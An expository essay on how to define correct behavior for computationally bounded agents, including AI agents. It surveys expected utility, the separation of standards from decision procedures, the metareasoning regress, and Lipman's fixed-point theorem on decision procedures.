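# Specifying correct behavior for AI agents with limited computation: the metareasoning regress and the answers to it

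## What a standard of correct behavior has to do

A resource-bounded agent has too little time, memory or computing power to work out the best action in every situation. This is true of every person and every computer program that acts on the world, from a chess engine to an AI agent that repairs software. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all tried to define correct behavior for such agents, and they run into the same difficulty. It seems unreasonable to fault an agent for missing a best action it had no means of finding. It seems fairer to ask how well the agent used the computation it had, but choosing how to use computation also takes computation.

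This is a practical matter for AI agents in 2026 because they decide at run time how hard to think. Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent keeps deciding how much computation, money and human attention to use in deciding what to do. Anyone who calls such an agent's behavior correct is judging its use of those resources as well as the resulting action.

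A standard is a rule that determines which behavior counts as correct, whether or not the agent uses that rule to decide what to do. Most of decision theory starts from a single standard.

### Expected utility and the chess clock

That standard is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

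$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the formula to a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees 5, while leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Anyone who adopts this standard therefore has to specify how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking alone doesn't determine the right choice.

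An agent can maximize expected utility without knowing the future. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that the expectation is taken over the agent's own beliefs, so a walker who trusts a good forecast and gets soaked has made no mistake. But the standard does require the agent to finish calculating that expectation. Chess isolates this requirement because both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, so a program that hasn't found the best move lacks only computation.

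Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, one of the first papers on computer chess, showed how far a machine falls short of the computation needed to check every line of play. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, a set of university lecture notes, retraces the estimate. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 1,000 ways for White and Black to move once each. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which makes $1000^{40}$, or $10^{120}$, lines of play. The estimate is that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, though the division actually comes to about $10^{106}$ years. Hsu puts modern hardware at about $10^{8}$ times faster, but the search would still take far too long. Better search methods can skip most of the lines without changing the result, but far too many remain.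 A table with the right move for every position would remove the need for search, but no computer could store it.

A chess player with two hours for forty moves has an average of three minutes for each. Russell and Subramanian conclude more generally that outside trivial environments no agent maximizes expected utility at every instant, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Some programs eventually find the move that would have been best when they started computing, but Russell and Subramanian consider this a poor goal, because a chess program of this kind may take $10^{50}$ times too long to pick the right move.

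### Action, computation and program

Suppose a chess program searches for four minutes and then plays a rook move that loses. We can judge three things separately, and the verdicts may differ: the action (the rook move), the computation (the search that led to it), and the program (the code that ran this search and would run other searches in other positions).

If the refutation of the rook move lay deeper than any search could reach in the time available, the action was bad, but the computation may have been sensible. If the program instead spent its four minutes comparing two moves that both win easily, it wasted the computation, though its action was fine. Whether the program itself is good is a separate question. A program that gives every move three minutes wastes time whenever only one move is legal, but it could still be a good program if a subtler rule for dividing the time would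 use more time than it saved.

Object-level reasoning is about what to do, such as working out in chess that if the bishop takes the pawn, the knight attacks the queen. Meta-level reasoning is about how to do that reasoning, such as deciding whether to look further into the pawn capture, consider another move, or stop and play. Russell and Subramanian describe a meta-level machine that selects the steps of the search and an object-level machine that carries them out. Time spent at either level counts against the same clock. In their model, a program that has not yet answered is still acting, because at that moment it takes a null action, which may be harmful.

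They prefer to judge the program, because designers control programs directly and control computations and actions only through them. That choice is open to dispute, and moral philosophers debated a very similar one before computer scientists did.

### Standards and decision procedures

If an agent had to calculate expected utility, the chess figures would rule it out as a standard. The fullest discussion of whether an agent must calculate its standard concerns act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could live by it. Someone who stops to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with those of not saving him has, in effect, already decided against saving him.

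Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections confuse two things a theory might supply, an account of what makes acts right and a decision procedure, which is the method by which an agent arrives at an action. The two are logically independent, so proving that a procedure is hopeless does not refute the account of rightness. Bales (1973), in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of the argument, adds an example. A man in a burning building who stopped to calculate his body's mass, to learn whether a jump from the window would kill him, would die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are no help in dealing with the world.

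This is why a standard can apply to an agent that never computes it. Whether an act did the most good depends on its results and the results of the alternatives, regardless of what the agent was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the family of views that judge acts by their consequences) gives the example of investing in stocks. The criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to decide may still be to buy an index fund.

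Decision theory also leaves open how an agent gets to preferences that meet its criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the main question of the normative theory is what criteria an agent's preferences should satisfy.

Railton (1984) pushed the separation further with the example of emergencies. The best outcome in an emergency often requires acting too quickly to weigh consequences, so a person who wants the best outcomes has reason to cultivate a disposition to help at once. Now and then this disposition will lead the person to give misguided help that a moment's thought would have prevented. Refining the disposition to avoid such mistakes has drawbacks of its own, and nobody could refine it perfectly. Railton concludes that in these cases the disposition was the best one to have, but the act was still wrong. He contrasts this with the philosopher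 Robert Adams's proposal that an act is a duty exactly when the most useful kind of conscience would demand it, which makes the status of the act depend on the quality of the disposition.

Almost the same disagreement arises for machines. When a well-designed agent does something harmful that a longer computation would have prevented, a judge who follows Railton will call the action incorrect but may still recommend leaving the program unchanged, while a judge who follows Adams will find no error. Railton's approach seems better for anyone who has to learn from failures, because it records the harmful action as incorrect.

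Some philosophers are uneasy about separating the standard of right action from the procedure for deciding what to do. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, but argues that it can be problematic to do so while denying rules any part in what makes an act right. A designer creates the same mismatch by training an agent to follow rules and then grading it purely by outcomes. Others object that a standard has no force if agents ignore it when they decide. Bales answers that the standard can still be used to judge decision procedures, since a rule of thumb works well if its acceptance increases the number of right acts. Railton treats the choice of procedure as an empirical question, "though not an easy one".

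That answer relieves the agent of the calculation, but someone still has to find out which procedure does well by the standard, and someone may also have to find out how well a particular action did.

### Designer, agent and overseer

A standard of correct behavior involves three parties: the designer, who writes the standard and often builds the agent; the agent, whose behavior the standard covers; and the overseer, who applies the standard to what the agent did. One person can fill two of these roles, and the overseer may be a program. All three have limited computation. This is easy to forget about the designer and the overseer, because discussions of bounded agents tend to describe the agent's limits from the viewpoint of someone with unlimited computation.

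*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) lists three limits that apply to human designers and overseers. People have limited time, well under a million hours of experience in a lifetime. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain with a fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. The limit on communication matters here because a designer who understands a task thoroughly cannot pass that understanding directly to the overseer. She can pass on a text, but the overseer must apply it to cases the designer may never have thought of.

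Software avoids some of these limits. Engineers can copy what one system has learned into another, and they can buy more computing power for an automated overseer, though that power is still finite and may have to be divided among the decisions of many agents. The designer, the agent and the overseer also face their limits at different times. A designer may have months but has to provide for situations that have not arisen yet. The agent can observe the actual situation but may have only a few seconds to decide. The overseer reviews the decision later, when its outcome may be known, which helps, but the outcomes of the options the agent did not take cannot be observed.

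### Three tests

A standard that these parties can use has to pass three tests.

1. It is well defined: it gives a verdict on every case within its scope.
2. It is attainable: some program that the agent can run satisfies it.
3. It is checkable: a judge with limited computation can tell whether the agent satisfied it.

The standard "in every chess position, play a best move before the clock runs out" is well defined. A best move is one that secures the best result the position allows. The rules bring every game to an end, so one could in principle work backward from the final positions and label every position a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Those labels determine which legal moves are best, even in positions where nobody knows the answer.

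Given Shannon's figures, no designer can supply a program that outputs a best move every time, as the standard requires. Russell and Subramanian warn against imposing constraints like this, which no program could meet. Railton counts an act as available when an agent that tried to perform it would succeed. By that measure the best move is always available, since a chess program can output any legal move, so someone judging actions one by one would never notice that the standard is impossible to meet.

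The overseer can easily check half of the standard by reading the clock, but to certify the move she would need the same labels that the agent lacked. A stronger engine running overnight will expose many bad moves, but if it finds no fault with a move, that does not prove the move was best. Endings with seven pieces or fewer are an exception, because complete tables of them exist.

Whether a standard is attainable or checkable depends on who has the information needed to meet it or check it. Griffiths gives the example of a Rubik's cube. A gigantic lookup table could list the shortest solution from every starting position, which is never more than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take around 50, using methods that fit into a short booklet. The standard "solve the cube in the fewest possible moves" is well defined for everyone. If only the overseer has the table, the overseer can check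 the standard but the agent cannot attain it. If only the agent has it, the agent can meet the standard every time, but the overseer sees only that the cube was solved, not whether the solution was the shortest. We should expect the second case wherever the agent is the most capable of the three parties.

A standard can be well defined, attainable and checkable but still be worthless. For example, a program that picks legal moves at random satisfies the standard "make a legal move before the clock runs out". Russell and Subramanian rule out such standards by also requiring that designers aim for a property people care about in a real system.

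## The regress argument and its premises

The statistician Leonard Savage did much to make expected utility the accepted standard of rational choice with his 1954 book. In 1967 he published a puzzle about his own theory. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Savage's postulates require people to act on everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from facts the bettor already knows, so they require her to bet on the correct digit. To do that she would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

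Suppose the prize is $10 and computing the digit costs $20. A guess is right one time in ten, so it is worth $1 on average, while computing the digit loses $10 for certain. The bettor should therefore guess. Savage's theory cannot give this verdict, because a bettor who satisfies its postulates already gives the correct digit a probability of 1. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, traces the suspicion to Savage's 1954 book, where Savage considered treating calculation as an act that a person decides on, and expected the attempt to end in "fruitless and endless regression".

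Icard finds two difficulties in the puzzle. One is that the theory assumes that people know every logical consequence of what they know. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who replied to Savage in the same journal issue, called this problem "entirely general". The economist Barton Lipman uses a workaround that he credits to Hacking. In Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), an agent treats a consequence it has not worked out as uncertain. The bettor then gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. Nine of those digits are logically impossible, and the bettor rules them out by computing the right one.

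That makes the guess worth $1. The other difficulty remains, because choosing between guessing and computing is also a decision. The bettor may not know how long the computation would take, or whether her computer can do it at all, and finding out takes more thought.

### The argument in steps

The metareasoning regress is the series of problems that arises when each choice of how to reason itself requires reasoning. The argument from this regress against standards of correct behavior runs as follows.

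1. A choice is correct only if it is the best one available.
2. Finding the best one takes computation, which has a cost.
3. So the agent also chooses how to compute, and a verdict on its behavior has to cover that choice.
4. Steps 1 and 2 apply to the choice of how to compute as well, and to the choice of how to make that choice, and so on upward.
5. So no level of choice settles whether the agent behaved correctly.

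Lipman considers the argument in economics, where some theorists explain imperfect actions by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the effort that deciding takes. He asks why people would choose procedures perfectly if they choose actions imperfectly because doing better takes more effort.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. An endless series of questions is harmless if they all have the same answer. The argument also requires that the answers keep changing from one level to the next, or that each answer depends on the one above it.

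### An example with payoffs

In an example adapted from Lipman, an agent can take action 0, which yields 100, or action 1, which yields either 0 or 200 depending on the result of a hard calculation. Lipman's calculation is testing whether a given 500-digit number is prime. A modern computer can do that quickly, so this version assumes a harder calculation. The agent considers the two results equally likely, so both actions are worth 100 on average.

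If the agent calculates first, it can take action 1 when that yields 200 and otherwise take action 0, which yields 100. Its expected utility is then 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, a gain of 50 minus the utility lost by calculating. Suppose that loss is 10 or 90 with equal probability. The average loss is 50, so an agent that doesn't know the loss gains nothing on average by calculating. An agent that learned the loss beforehand would calculate only when it was 10, for a net gain of 40 half the time. Learning the loss is therefore worth 20, minus any utility lost in learning it.

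That cost may be uncertain too. The table continues the example with costs in the same proportions.

| What the agent could find out | What knowing it is worth | What finding out costs (equal odds) |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff of action 1 | 50 | 10 or 90 |
| The cost of that calculation | 20 | 4 or 36 |
| The cost of learning that cost | 8 | 1.6 or 14.4 |
| The cost of learning that one | 3.2 | 0.64 or 5.76 |

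In every row the average cost equals the benefit, so the agent can't use averages to decide whether to do the computation, and it always has a reason to look one row further down. But the stakes shrink by 60 percent with each row. Ten rows below the first, the benefit is about 0.005 units.

Hacking's answer to the regress relies on stakes like these becoming negligible. A programmer may spend ten minutes working out whether to run an exact calculation or an approximate simulation that will take hours. The programmer can sensibly ignore the ten minutes, and in general "the cost of meta-thinking gets rounded off". Icard accepts this for the programmer but asks how anyone knows that it holds elsewhere. In the table, rounding off is safe ten rows down but not in the second row, where the agent might give up 36 for something worth 20.

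If every inquiry uses at least 1 unit of the agent's resources, the series even has a definite end. Learning how much an inquiry uses is then worth at least 1 unit less than the inquiry itself, so within 50 rows no further inquiry can be worthwhile. An outside theorist can work back from that point and determine what the agent should do in every row without using any of the agent's resources, but the agent would have to use some of them to do the same calculation.

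### Deliberation without end

Smith (1991) asks in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem. The answer depends on what continues without end.

The most familiar version of the regress concerns deliberation. The agent has to decide how to decide how to decide, and so on, and never acts. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this version against the view that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it, since the planning would need intelligent planning of its own. Wolfgang Schwarz raises it while discussing whether an agent that must go left or right should count "calculate the expected utilities" as a third option. One possible reply is that calculating competes only with other processes, such as trusting one's instinct, because nobody can go left without using some process. But if the agent had to choose a process first, it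 would need another process to make that choice, and Schwarz points out that people plainly do not go through infinitely many steps to make a decision.

This version needs a premise that is missing from the five steps: the agent must make every choice by deliberating, and must finish each one before starting on the choice below. Bales distinguishes a standard from a decision procedure, and on that distinction an overseer can judge how an agent used its time even if the agent never thought about how to use it. The regress of deliberation rules out one procedure, "before making any choice, work out the best way to make it". A program that follows this procedure never acts, so no agent could meet a standard that included it.

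Icard reaches a similar conclusion from three claims that cannot all be true: that we can consult our decision theory in any situation, that consulting it is a form of deliberation, and that in some situations, such as when a driver approaches a fork at top speed, the theory recommends no deliberation. Icard gives up the first claim.

Icard then sketches an agent that can think about its own thinking to any depth and still act. Whenever the agent faces a decision, it runs an automatic check with two possible results, think or act. If the result is "think", the agent asks itself one question, which may be about the world or about how best to reason, and then runs the check again. It never deliberates about whether to run the check, so it can start right away. The check has to take little computation and be fairly reliable. Icard leaves tests of the design to later work.

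He did simulate a simpler version of it. His agents chose among actions worth up to 100 and could improve their choices by drawing random samples from a small model of the world. Each sample reduced the agent's score by an amount that varied from problem to problem. Seven agents always drew a fixed number of samples, between one and nine. An eighth used a short rule that set the number according to the deduction, from 15 samples when it was smallest to one when it was largest. Consulting the rule incurred the same deduction as an extra sample. Over 100,000 problems, the eighth agent averaged 68.5, compared with 67.4 for the best of the others. The margin is small, but the agent gained more from following the rule without questioning it than it lost by consulting it.

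### A problem nobody can finish stating

Lipman describes a different regress, which arises for an economist trying to predict the agent's choice. The economist begins by listing two actions, 0 and 1. But the agent could also do the calculation or approximate it, so she adds those options. The agent may not know whether its calculator can handle the calculation, so she also adds buying a book of algorithms and learning a programming language. Each addition brings new uncertainty and new ways to resolve it.

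The agent can still act, and may take action 0 in half a second while the economist is still listing its options. But without a complete list, she cannot say which option was "the best one available". If the list could never be completed, a standard built on step 1 would not be well defined. This regress relies on step 4 and on the assumption that every new option is uncertain in some new way. Lipman proves that in his model the list stops growing if one extends it far enough.

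Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the same difficulty in a few lines of algebra. A perfectly rational agent picks the policy π with the highest utility U(π). An agent that allows for the cost C(π) of evaluating policies solves this problem instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\{U(\pi) - C(\pi)\}$$

If we write U′(π) for the difference, the agent is again looking for the policy that maximizes a function, as a perfectly rational agent would. Evaluating U′ also takes computation, which the formula omits. Subtracting a term for that computation produces another function to maximize, which omits the computation needed to evaluate it. Ortega and colleagues add that the new problem is typically harder than the old one. They conclude that no agent can fully grasp its own resources for deliberation. In their view, agents may still find metareasoning useful,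 but it cannot define bounded rationality.

Their alternative is to leave the cost out of the agent's reasoning. The agent tries to maximize U, runs out of resources unexpectedly, and commits to the policy it has reached. To an outside observer, it appears to have been maximizing U − C. In the payoff example, an agent that loses its computer halfway through the calculation and takes the sure 100 appears to have judged that the calculation would cost more than 50.

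This removes the regress for an agent whose stopping time comes from outside. It is less helpful for the AI agents that Foster describes, which decide for themselves how much to think. The model also assumes that whenever the interruption comes, the agent holds the best policy for some level of cost. A poorly organized search would not guarantee this, and someone has to organize the search. The algebra behind the claim that no agent can fully grasp its own resources shows that each formula in the series omits a cost. It doesn't rule out the series reaching a formula that further corrections leave unchanged, which is the possibility Lipman explores.

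### Defenses that run out

Someone may also ask what justifies the way the agent decided. Suppose a programmer makes her chess program think longer when two moves look equally good. She defends the change by saying that the new version won most of 1,000 test games. If asked why 1,000 games against those opponents are a good test, she cites earlier projects. If asked how she knows those projects were a good guide, she probably has no more tests to cite. She could run more, but that would take time away from improving the program, and her checking would still have to stop at some procedure.

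That last procedure may be excellent, but nobody has shown that it is. So this regress of justification needs its own additional premise, that a choice is correct only if someone has shown it to be correct. Without that premise, a program can meet a standard even if nobody can tell that it does. The regress casts doubt on whether anyone can check that a program meets the standard.

Philosophers of knowledge face the same regress when every belief needs another belief to support it, and their answers carry over to procedures. Perhaps some procedures need no defense, or procedures can support one another. Perhaps an endless chain of defenses is acceptable as long as nobody has to state it in full, though such a chain is of little use to an overseer with limited time.

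In a program that learns a game by playing against itself, both the learning rule and the quick judgments of single positions go unexamined. The programmers fix the learning rule, and training usually doesn't change it. Training constantly changes the quick judgments, but the program makes them faster than anyone could defend them one by one. A workable defense has to cover a whole class of judgments at once, for instance by measuring how often they lead to wins.

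### Whether the levels agree

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, rejects Ryle's view that a theory is absurd as soon as it leads to an infinite regress. Game theorists often assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without limit. Nobody considers this absurd, and one can define common knowledge without mentioning infinity. Mongin considers a regress of decisions harmless if it converges, that is, if every level above a certain point recommends the same thing.

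He then argues that the regress of optimization often fails to converge. His example, adapted from work he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988, is a firm that has to set its output when wages may vary. A rule $r$ assigns an output to each wage $e$, and the profit is $U(e, r(e))$. Suppose the best output is 10 when wages are low and 6 when they are high. The best rule at the first level is then "10 if low, 6 if high". But the firm employs programmers to work out its output, at a cost $C_1(e, r)$ that depends on the wage and the rule. Taking them into account, it should choose for each wage the rule that solves

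$$\max_{r}\,\{U(e, r(e)) - C_1(e, r)\}$$

Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to implement the more distinct decisions it contains. When wages are low, the rule "always 10" leads to the same output as the original rule at a lower cost, and when they are high, so does "always 6". The firm therefore replaces the original rule with a second-level rule, "adopt 'always 10' if wages are low and 'always 6' if they are high", which itself contains two distinct decisions. At the third level a simpler rule replaces this one in the same way, and the replacements never end. Each calculation leaves out the cost of carrying it out, which the next level includes.

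Mongin calls a principle reflectively coherent if applying it to a situation leads to the same conclusion as applying it both to the situation and to the way one applied it. Optimization fails this test in the case of the firm, and he concludes that optimizing can be positively irrational.

The example is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If all constant rules cost the same, then at every level of the series the firm produces 10 when wages are low and 6 when they are high. The output stays the same even though the rules keep changing, so an overseer who judged only the output could easily reach a verdict. Mongin mentions looser definitions of convergence, based on first-level decisions or on utility, but finds them less plausible. He also concedes that the regress would change completely if the wage did not affect the costs at all levels, and describes his case as a burden-of-proof argument,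 not an impossibility theorem.

Some economists dismiss reflective coherence as irrelevant. That may be fair if they only want to predict behavior, but Mongin is asking whether optimizing is rational, and he compares an incoherent principle to imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant. Others object that people reason through only a few levels, so the costs of reasoning at higher levels don't matter to them. Mongin replies that the theorist still needs those costs, because someone who claims that agents optimize only up to level three has to explain why stopping there was optimal or give up the claim that they optimize.

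The remaining objection is that every decision principle leads to a regress, so the regress cannot count against optimization in particular. Mongin answers with a routine that optimizes up to some level and then sticks with what it has. This routine converges trivially but, as he admits, may be grossly inefficient, so reflective coherence can't be enough to make a standard worth having.

### Which step to give up

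Mongin attacks step 1, that only the best available choice is correct. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, rejects it with the example of a shopper named David, who takes the nearest can of chickpeas, checks the date on the milk, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. He doesn't turn the carton over, because the eggs fell out the one time he tried. Some other can might be very slightly safer, but comparing them all would take more effort than it is worth. Weatherson concludes that David should not try to maximize expected utility, since using a procedure that takes less effort is worth a small loss of expected utility.

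That seems right about the chickpeas. But if "worth giving up" means that the procedure that takes less effort gives a better total after subtracting the effort of deciding, then step 1 still holds for procedures, and the regress can start from there. To escape it, we need a reason to prefer that procedure that doesn't depend on its being the best.

One can also restrict step 4. Icard's automatic check is part of how the agent is built, so the agent never chooses to run it, and the series of the agent's own choices ends there. But the designer chose the check and could have chosen a better or worse one. Judging her choice brings back steps 1 and 2, though her conditions are easier because she usually has more time than the agent and can spread the work over every decision the program will ever make.

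Whether a choice counts as correct also depends on what "available" means in step 1. Icard imagines someone entering a maze for the first time. She is physically able to walk straight to the exit, but telling her to do so wouldn't help. She can, however, follow the advice "try the leftmost path first and backtrack when necessary." Icard says that when she is deliberating, her options should include only paths she knows how to follow. Someone assessing her afterward may include others, because the criticism can improve her next attempt. She and the assessor will therefore sometimes disagree about whether she chose correctly, even if both accept all five steps.

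Lipman keeps step 1 but takes "best" to mean what the agent perceives as best. He argues that if an agent sees one option as the best it has, only whim could explain its choosing another. The only difficulty left is describing what the agent perceives, including every way it could improve its perceptions. He accepts that this description leads up through the levels of step 4, but he denies step 5, the claim that the levels never settle anything.

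## Lipman's theorem: where the regress converges

The main theorem of Lipman's 1991 paper shows that an economist who keeps adding ways of deciding, and then ways of choosing among those, will under weak conditions reach a list that needs no further additions. Readers sometimes take the paper to prove the opposite, that the regress makes it impossible to define the best way to decide. This misreading may come from the paper's two negative results, which show that simpler versions of the construction fall short of such a list.

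### Building the list

Lipman starts with a set of actions, $D_0$, and a set of states, $S_0$. A state is one way things might be, as far as the agent can tell. Since the agent hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows, some of its states may be logically impossible. In the example of the sure 100 and the action that yields 0 or 200, $S_0$ has two states, one for each result of the hard calculation, and one of them contradicts arithmetic. A function $u_0$ gives the value the agent assigns to each action in each state.

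A computation is a function that assigns an output to every state, so the agent learns something about which state it is in by running one. The hard calculation outputs "yes" in one state and "no" in the other, so the agent can discard the state that doesn't match the output. Lipman calls the outputs words and the set of all words the language, $L$.

A decision procedure is a tree. At the root, the agent either takes an action, which ends the procedure, or runs a computation. Each possible output leads to its own branch, where the agent again chooses between acting and computing. For example, "Calculate, then take action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no" is a tree with one computation and two actions. A single action with no computation is also a procedure. Lipman writes $D(S)$ for the set of all procedures that use computations on the states in $S$.

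The first expansion is therefore $D_1 = D(S_0)$. But the agent may be unsure of things that $S_0$ leaves out, such as the cost of the calculation. Lipman represents this uncertainty with a second set of states, $S_1$, and combines it with $S_0$. Two possible results and two possible costs make four combined states. These allow new computations, such as looking up how long the calculation takes, and so new procedures, such as "look up the time, calculate if it is short, and otherwise take the sure 100". The agent may be unsure about those too, so the construction continues. Lipman requires only that adding options never changes how the agent sees the old ones, which is reasonable because the economist adds them.

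The construction reaches a fixed point when

$$D = D(S),$$

where $S$ covers all of the agent's uncertainty about the options in $D$. Every procedure for reducing that uncertainty is then already in $D$, so the economist has nothing left to add to either set.

### Two ways to fall short

If every function from states to words counts as a computation, no fixed point exists, because there are too many computations. For any subset of $S$, some computation outputs "yes" in exactly the states of that subset and "no" in all the others, so there are at least as many computations as subsets. There are also at least as many procedures as computations, since the agent can run any computation and then act. Every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members, so $D$ must be larger than $S$. Lipman asks how $S$ could then capture all the uncertainty about $D$.

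Ten states allow 1,024 yes-or-no computations. If each of these may be easy or hard to carry out, independently of the others, the agent needs $2^{1024}$ states to describe its uncertainty about their difficulty, and those states allow vastly more computations.

The argument depends heavily on that independence. If one unknown, such as the speed of the agent's computer, determined how long every computation takes, adding a few more states would complete the list. Lipman rules this out by assuming that new procedures always bring some new uncertainty. He considers it far too strong to assume that the uncertainty runs out after finitely many levels, because it represents the limits of the agent's rationality. His view seems right for a person facing an unfamiliar problem, but less clearly right for a program that its designers have timed on millions of similar problems.

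Lipman instead limits how much a single computation can reveal by letting it draw on at most $\xi$ of the sets $S_0, S_1, S_2, \ldots$. This limit excludes little, since $\xi$ can be a very large infinite number.

Even with this limit, pooling the results of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on generally doesn't give a fixed point. Let $D_\omega$ be the set of all procedures from the finite levels, and $S^\omega$ the combination of all their states. Take a procedure that runs one computation about $S_0$, then one about $S_1$, then one about $S_2$, without end. It belongs to $D(S^\omega)$, because all its computations concern states in $S^\omega$. But no finite level contains it, since it always goes on to run a computation about a higher one. So $D_\omega$ is missing at least one procedure from $D(S^\omega)$ and isn't a fixed point.

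This procedure never acts, but Lipman keeps such procedures in the model, partly because no algorithm can tell, for every procedure, whether it will stop. Excluding them would not solve the problem anyway. Suppose the agent's first computation can output any whole number, and if it outputs $n$, the agent runs one computation about $S_n$ and then acts. The agent always acts after two computations, yet no finite level contains the whole tree.

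Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir had shown in 1985 that in a similar hierarchy from game theory, made up of beliefs about other people's beliefs, the probabilities at the finite levels determine the probabilities for the whole hierarchy. One could try the same with procedures by cutting the endless one off after $n$ steps and having the agent take some fixed action. As $n$ grows, these shortened versions come ever closer to the original, but the agent's opinion of them need not approach its opinion of the original, since it may like every shortened version and strongly dislike the endless one.

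### Counting past infinity

Lipman's remedy is to continue the construction beyond the finite levels, using ordinals to number the levels. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is $\omega$, followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and eventually $\omega+\omega$. Ordinals such as $\omega$ and $\omega+\omega$, which have no ordinal immediately before them, are called limit ordinals. At each limit ordinal, Lipman pools everything from the earlier levels and then continues the construction. The endless procedure enters the list at level $\omega+1$.

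Going further does not automatically help. At $\omega+\omega$, an agent could run one computation about level $\omega+1$, then one about level $\omega+2$, and so on, and the hierarchy would again omit this procedure. Whether a limit ordinal helps depends on its cofinality, which is the length of the shortest increasing sequence of smaller ordinals that has it as its limit. The cofinality of $\omega$ is $\omega$, because any finite list of finite numbers has a largest member. The cofinality of $\omega+\omega$ is also $\omega$. But $\omega_1$, the first ordinal with uncountably many ordinals below it, has a larger cofinality, because no sequence of smaller ordinals numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on has it as its limit.

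A procedure is missing from level $\alpha$ only if its computations climb all the way to $\alpha$. Whether they can do so depends on how many computations the procedure contains and on how many levels each of them can draw on. To count the computations, Lipman uses histories. A history is a record of the computations the agent has run so far and their outputs, and the procedure specifies at most one next computation for each history. If $H_d$ is the set of histories that procedure $d$ can generate, and # stands for the size of a set, Theorem 1 states that for a limit ordinal $\alpha$,

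$$D_\alpha = D(S^\alpha) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathrm{cf}(\alpha) > \max\{\xi, \#H_d\} \text{ for every } d \in D(S^\alpha).$$

Theorem 2 limits the number of histories. One computation has at most as many outputs as there are words, two in a row have at most the square of that number, and so on:

$$\#H_d \le \sum_{n<\omega} (\#L)^n.$$

This bound is the same at every level, and for any cardinal, some limit ordinal has a larger cofinality. Lipman concludes that some $\alpha$ satisfies the condition in Theorem 1, so a fixed point exists. For example, if the words are finite strings of characters and each computation draws on finitely many levels, a procedure can generate at most countably many histories, so $\omega_1$ is high enough.

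The shorter sequence suffices if the language is finite, every procedure has a maximum number of steps, and $\xi$ is finite, because $D_\omega$ is then already a fixed point. The language can also be infinite if each computation has only finitely many possible outputs. Lipman is reluctant to impose a maximum number of steps on all procedures, because there is usually time for one more computation. But an AI agent with a deadline plausibly meets all of the conditions, since it can take only a limited number of steps and can read and write only a limited amount in each. There are still infinitely many finite levels, but every procedure such an agent could use belongs to one of them.

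### What the fixed point leaves out

For someone writing a standard, the theorem removes the objection that the list of options might never be complete. But Lipman doesn't prove that the list has a best member. Suppose an agent can keep checking its answer, and each check adds half as much to its net payoff as the one before. One more check would always be better, but an agent that never stops gets nothing, so no option is best. This example can't arise if every computation reduces the payoff by at least some fixed amount, as it does on real machines.

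The proof also gives no method for finding the fixed point. It takes the agent's perceptions as given, and Lipman acknowledges that a complete model would derive them from the facts of the problem. This is difficult because even the layout of a problem can matter to an agent that doesn't see all its implications. He imagines a player with 45,000 strategies listed in rows. If the second strategy is better than the first, the player will probably notice. If someone moves the second strategy to row 20,000, the player may well miss it, although the game hasn't changed. Two players can therefore have different fixed points for the same game, and one may play far worse while still choosing what it perceives as best.

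The theorem requires nothing of the agent, because only the economist works through the levels. An overseer who wanted to use the completed list would be in the economist's position, knowing that the list exists but not having it.

Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve an agent's uncertainty about that same procedure. Looking up how long a calculation takes doesn't reveal how long the lookup takes. A second procedure can reveal that, but the agent will be uncertain about the second procedure. So even with a complete list of options, an agent couldn't meet a standard that required it to be certain about its way of deciding before using it.

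### Worlds where arithmetic fails

Logical omniscience is Jaakko Hintikka's name for the assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know. He proposed dropping it by admitting "impossible possible worlds", states that the agent considers possible although logic excludes them. Lipman assumed a set of such states in 1991, but in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) he derived them from the agent's choices.

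Lipman gives the example of a person offered either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 has a certain value and otherwise contains $200. If the box in fact contains $200, then under standard theory the person takes the box, because it pays $200 in every consistent state. Someone who takes the $100 evidently considers it possible that the box is empty, so a model of that person must include a state in which the box is empty.

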